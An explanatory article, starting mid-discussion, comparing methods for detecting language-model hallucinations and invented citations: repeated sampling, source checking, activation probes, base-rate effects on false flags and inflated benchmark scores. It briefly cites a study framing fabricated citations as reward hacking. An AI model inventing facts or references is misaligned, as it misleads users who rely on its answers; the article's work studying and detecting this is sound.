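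All these methods fail on the last row of the table, where the model repeats the misprint it learned. Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would reveal nothing more. A habitual guess can also go undetected. If the model answers "1 January" eight times out of ten and gives two other dates once each, the semantic entropy is 0.64, below the cut-off of 1.

Comparing several companies' models can help, because different models are unlikely to invent the same thing independently. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references from ten commercial models. Accuracy rose from 28.6 to 88.9 percent when a reference recurred in the same model's repeated answers, and from 16.5 to 95.6 percent when at least three models gave the same reference. But companies train on many of the same web pages, so a nonexistent reference that people have copied into papers could pass this test.

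### Checking claims against sources

Programs such as FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) compare a text with outside evidence. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A program extracts claims from the text, searches for evidence on each one, and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

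Suppose a chatbot writes, "Holdner, who was born on 1 April, studied in Graz and won a regional piano prize in 1989." The program might split this into four claims:

- Holdner was born on 1 April.
- Holdner studied in Graz.
- Holdner won a regional piano prize.
- She won that prize in 1989.

The school's website supports the birthday. If nothing online mentions Graz, the verdict should be "insufficient information", because the claim may still be true. Claim checking can catch an error that a model repeats every time, such as 11 April, but only if the checker finds a better source than the concert programme.

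Checking a reference means confirming that the source exists and that it contains what the text attributes to it. The first check is mostly a database search. To make sure the works in its questions did not exist, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) searched four large indexes for each invented title. It discarded any title within three single-character changes of a real one or too close in meaning to a top search result. In a trial, this procedure caught all 30 near-duplicates but also rejected three of six pairs of related but different papers. These false matches did no harm because the aim was to discard doubtful questions. In a fabrication detector, such loose matching could let an invented title pass because a similar paper exists.

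A real reference may contain a small mistake, such as the wrong year, which also complicates the first check. Naboulsi counts a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still leads to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it leads to a different one.

The text of a reference can help reveal that it was invented. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a classifier that uses only features of this text and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on references from models it had not been trained on. The most useful feature was the number of authors listed, which was lower in invented references. If a model learned to list more authors, this difference would disappear without the model becoming more accurate.

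For the second check, a person or program has to read the source. A title search would not reveal that the SimpleQA paper, which is real, was cited for a feature that the test lacks.

#### Costs and errors

Claim checking is too slow for a chat in which the answer appears as the user reads, though a lawyer can wait for it before filing a brief. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can produce tens of claims, and that each can require several searches and calls to a language model. At three searches and two calls per claim, a biography with 30 claims would need 90 searches and 60 calls.

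A model used to check for fabrications also makes mistakes. Obeso and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to check names, dates and similar details. To measure its errors, they planted 904 false details in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6 percent of them, but it also flagged 15.8 percent of the details they had left unchanged. On a sample of 50 details from models' own answers, it agreed with a person 84 percent of the time.

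A judge that relies on web search can also get worse without warning. Naboulsi found during data collection that the judge's searches had deteriorated, so the judge increasingly failed to confirm real works and classified them as fabricated. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits.

### Reading internal activity token by token

Obeso and colleagues used these slow checks to train a fast detector. They had several open models write long answers to questions about people, court cases, research and other subjects, and Claude labelled the details in them as supported or not. They then trained a probe to predict the labels from the model's internal activity. For each token i, it computes

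p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers that a late layer of the model produces for that token. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The calculation is so small that it adds almost nothing to the cost of writing the answer, and a warning can appear as soon as the model writes the suspect word.

A false detail may contain only one false token, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". Obeso and colleagues therefore gave each detail the score of its highest-scoring token. Early in training, they counted every token in a false detail as an error, which gave the probe plenty to learn from, and then gradually shifted the weight to the highest-scoring token alone.

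They also trained a stronger version that makes small adjustments to the language model itself. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so they recommend penalising changes to its output.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC scores were:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on many subjects | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
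| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probe was not trained on the medical questions, so its result on them is good evidence that it works on a new subject. The mathematics result is less clear. Mathematical solutions contain few names or dates to score, so Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token. A longer solution is more likely to contain a high-scoring token and probably more likely to contain a mistake, so length could account for part of the result.

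The labels are another weakness, because Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as fabricated if Claude found insufficient information about it. Holdner's real birthday could therefore be labeled "fabricated", and a probe might partly learn to flag obscure facts. The test answers were labeled the same way, so the scores would not reveal this.

#### New subjects and new models

Other detectors have transferred less well. Vaddi and Vaddi's neuron-based classifiers did little better than chance on new subjects, but Vaddi and Vaddi trained each classifier on a single subject, while Obeso and colleagues trained on many. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a detector trained on trivia and tested on DROP, a set of questions about passages of text. Its AUROC averaged 0.72 across Mistral, Qwen and Llama. It was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.71 for Qwen, which implies about 0.61 for Llama.

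How well a probe works also depends on the length of the answers it was trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. Developers therefore can't avoid the expense of labelling long texts by training on short trivia answers.

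People who use a commercial chatbot normally receive only its text, so they can't attach a probe to the chatbot itself. But they can have an open model reread the text and attach a probe to that model. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses a separate observer model.

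Obeso and colleagues kept each probe on its own model and changed only the text. *CHORD* (2026) instead applied probe weights trained on one model's internal activity directly to another's, and reports that the probes fell almost to chance. That failure is unsurprising, because the numbers in the same position can mean different things in different models, and it need not contradict the finding from Obeso and colleagues.

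An observer model can judge text only as well as its own knowledge allows. All five detectors did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the larger models stated true facts that smaller models had never learned. This could be a serious problem for anyone who uses a small open model to check a leading commercial one.

#### A comparison of 22 detectors

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B and three of them on eleven other open models. The best two were probes trained on labelled errors, one based on a method from 2023. Both scored about 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of answers on several subjects, and they averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. Methods that used no labels scored near chance.

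None of the 22 detectors did significantly better than chance on RAGTruth, in which a model answers from documents. Their scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.57. A model that misreports a document has the right information in its prompt, so a signal of missing knowledge may not help catch the error. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe also averages activity over the whole answer, so two wrong tokens out of 200 make up only 1 percent of the average. A token-by-token probe might do better, though Obeso and colleagues did not design theirs for errors about a supplied document.

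### Why most flags can be false

In long answers, Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70 percent of fabricated details when they flagged 10 percent of the sound ones. Suppose a developer runs such a probe on 1,000 claims, of which 2 percent are fabrications:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

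Of the 112 flagged claims, 98 (87.5 percent) are not fabrications. The probe is still informative, because only 0.7 percent of the claims it doesn't flag are fabrications. But someone who looked up every flagged claim would find nothing wrong with most of them, and might soon stop checking.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares one fabricated claim with one sound claim, regardless of how rare fabrications are. If 30 percent of the claims were fabrications, roughly HalluHard's best rate with web search, the same probe would produce 210 correct flags and 70 false ones, so only a quarter of its flags would be false. As models fabricate less, an unchanged detector's warnings therefore become less trustworthy. If only 2 percent of claims were fabrications, the probe would have to flag just 1.4 percent of sound claims, while still catching 14 of the 20 fabrications, for half its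 flags to be right.

In the tests reported in *HalluScan* (2026), 93 percent of answers to scientific questions were hallucinations, compared with 2.5 percent of answers to common-sense questions (5 out of 200). When cut-offs for flagging an answer were chosen on subjects with many errors, they did very badly on the common-sense questions. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.06 out of 1, compared with 0.05 for flagging every answer.

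A developer can also use a probe to stop the model and replace its answer with "I don't know". When Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, the model was more accurate on the questions it still answered, but reducing errors by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the right answers. They consider this loss too large for everyday use.

### Why some scores were too high

To score a detector, researchers first have to decide which answers are wrong. Many have done this with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common rule that counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order.

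Suppose the reference answer is "1 April". The wrong answer "1 May" shares one of its two words, scores 0.5 and passes. The correct answer "Mia Holdner, who teaches piano, was born on the first day of April" shares only "April", scores 0.13 and fails.

Because this rule tends to mark long answers as wrong, a detector can do well just by tracking length. On one set of questions, perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about its own wording, had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral 7B by the ROUGE rule. When a language model judged the answers by meaning instead, perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.584, and semantic entropy's fell from 0.836 to 0.729. Some scores for Llama 3.1 8B, however, rose under the better judge.

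The researchers also had three people assess 200 answers, including many on which ROUGE and the language model disagreed. The language model agreed with the human assessors much more often than ROUGE did. Even when the language model judged the answers, the average length of ten sampled answers was a fairly good detector. For Mistral, its score averaged 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length is a real clue, but it does little to identify which claim is false.

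*The Illusion of Progress* also counts refusals as hallucinations. A detector therefore scores higher if it flags "I don't know", and Kim and colleagues found that detectors already flag admissions of doubt more readily than confident fabrications.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found another source of inflated scores. In four of their six test collections, the prompt contained both the right answer and a false one. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that compared only the wording of answers, without using a language model's internal activity, scored 0.98. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reported that probes scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions, one of the highest results reported in 2026. Because the wording alone reveals so much, this score is weak evidence that the probes detect invention.

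Hussain and Kantarcioglu go further and argue that a detector that scores no better than the word comparison is not detecting hallucination. That doesn't quite follow, because the comparison uses the reference answer, and two methods can get the same score for different reasons. But a researcher who wants to show that a probe detects more than style needs a test that can't be solved by style alone.

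### Does a detector need examples of errors?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied whether a program could reliably detect whether a model hallucinates. They count a model as hallucinating if it can produce any statement that is not true.

The detector has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The list doesn't show which world is real. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. After each step, it outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

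Karbasi and colleagues prove that a program given only true statements can learn to detect fabrications exactly when it could identify the real world, out of a collection of possible worlds, from those statements. Dana Angluin's 1980 work on language learning had already shown that very few collections allow this.

To see the difficulty, imagine a model that can produce every statement on an endless list. Either all the statements are true or exactly one is false. The detector receives true statements, but at any moment infinitely many have yet to arrive. If statement 5,000 is missing, it may be false or it may simply come later. No finite number of true statements settles the matter. (Karbasi and colleagues' own example, in which the detector sees even numbers and the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, is actually an easy case. The smallest number it ever sees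 identifies the world.)

Labelled errors make detection possible. If every possible statement eventually reaches the detector labelled "true" or "false", the detector can check whether the model would produce each false one. It reports that the model doesn't hallucinate unless it finds a false statement that the model would produce. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of worlds, and they see the result as support for training on errors that experts have labelled.

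Their model is very different from a chatbot. It has no user prompts, every statement is clearly true or false, and the examples contain no mistakes. The detector has unlimited time and computing power, but it may never be possible to tell that it has reached the point where its guesses are right. It also determines only whether the language model ever hallucinates, whereas Holdner's nephew wants to check one date.

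The theorem therefore does not rule out semantic entropy, which needs no labelled errors. Semantic entropy uses the variation between answers, which the theoretical detector is not given, and it can be useful without always being right. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, it beat a classifier trained on labelled answers, by 0.79 to 0.69. But that classifier learned from only 400 examples per question set, while Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on about 25,000 answers and labelled many details in the long ones. With that much labelling, the probes did much better than semantic entropy on long answers.

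### Which method suits which error?

The three approaches respond to different things, so the best choice depends on the kind of error:

| Error | Repeated sampling | Checking sources | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented birthday that changes each time | Usually catches it | Catches it if a record of the date is online | Often catches it |
| An invented birthday that is always "1 January" | Usually misses it | Catches it if a record of the date is online | May catch it |
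| "11 April", learned from the misprint | Misses it | Catches it if the search finds a better source | Probably misses it |
| A slip, such as "1 May" for a date the model learned | Catches it if other samples give the right date | Catches it if a record of the date is online | May catch it |
| A reference to a nonexistent article | Often catches it | Catches it with a title search | May catch it |
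| A real article that doesn't support the claim | Unreliable | Catches it only by reading the article | Unreliable |

The entries for probes are the least certain, because researchers rarely separate inventions from other errors when they label training data. A probe trained on names and dates can also miss a false connection between real things. For example, it could miss a chatbot's false claim that Holdner studied under a famous pianist, because both people exist.

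Developers can combine the methods. In the example with 1,000 claims, they could run the probe, which takes little compute, on every claim and look up only the 112 it flagged. Suppose the search-based checker made errors at the rates that Obeso and colleagues measured for Claude, and that these errors were unrelated to the probe's. It would confirm about 11 of the 14 flagged fabrications and wrongly keep about 15 of the 98 false flags. About two in five of the remaining warnings would be correct, up from one in eight, but about nine of the 20 fabrications would still reach the reader without a warning.
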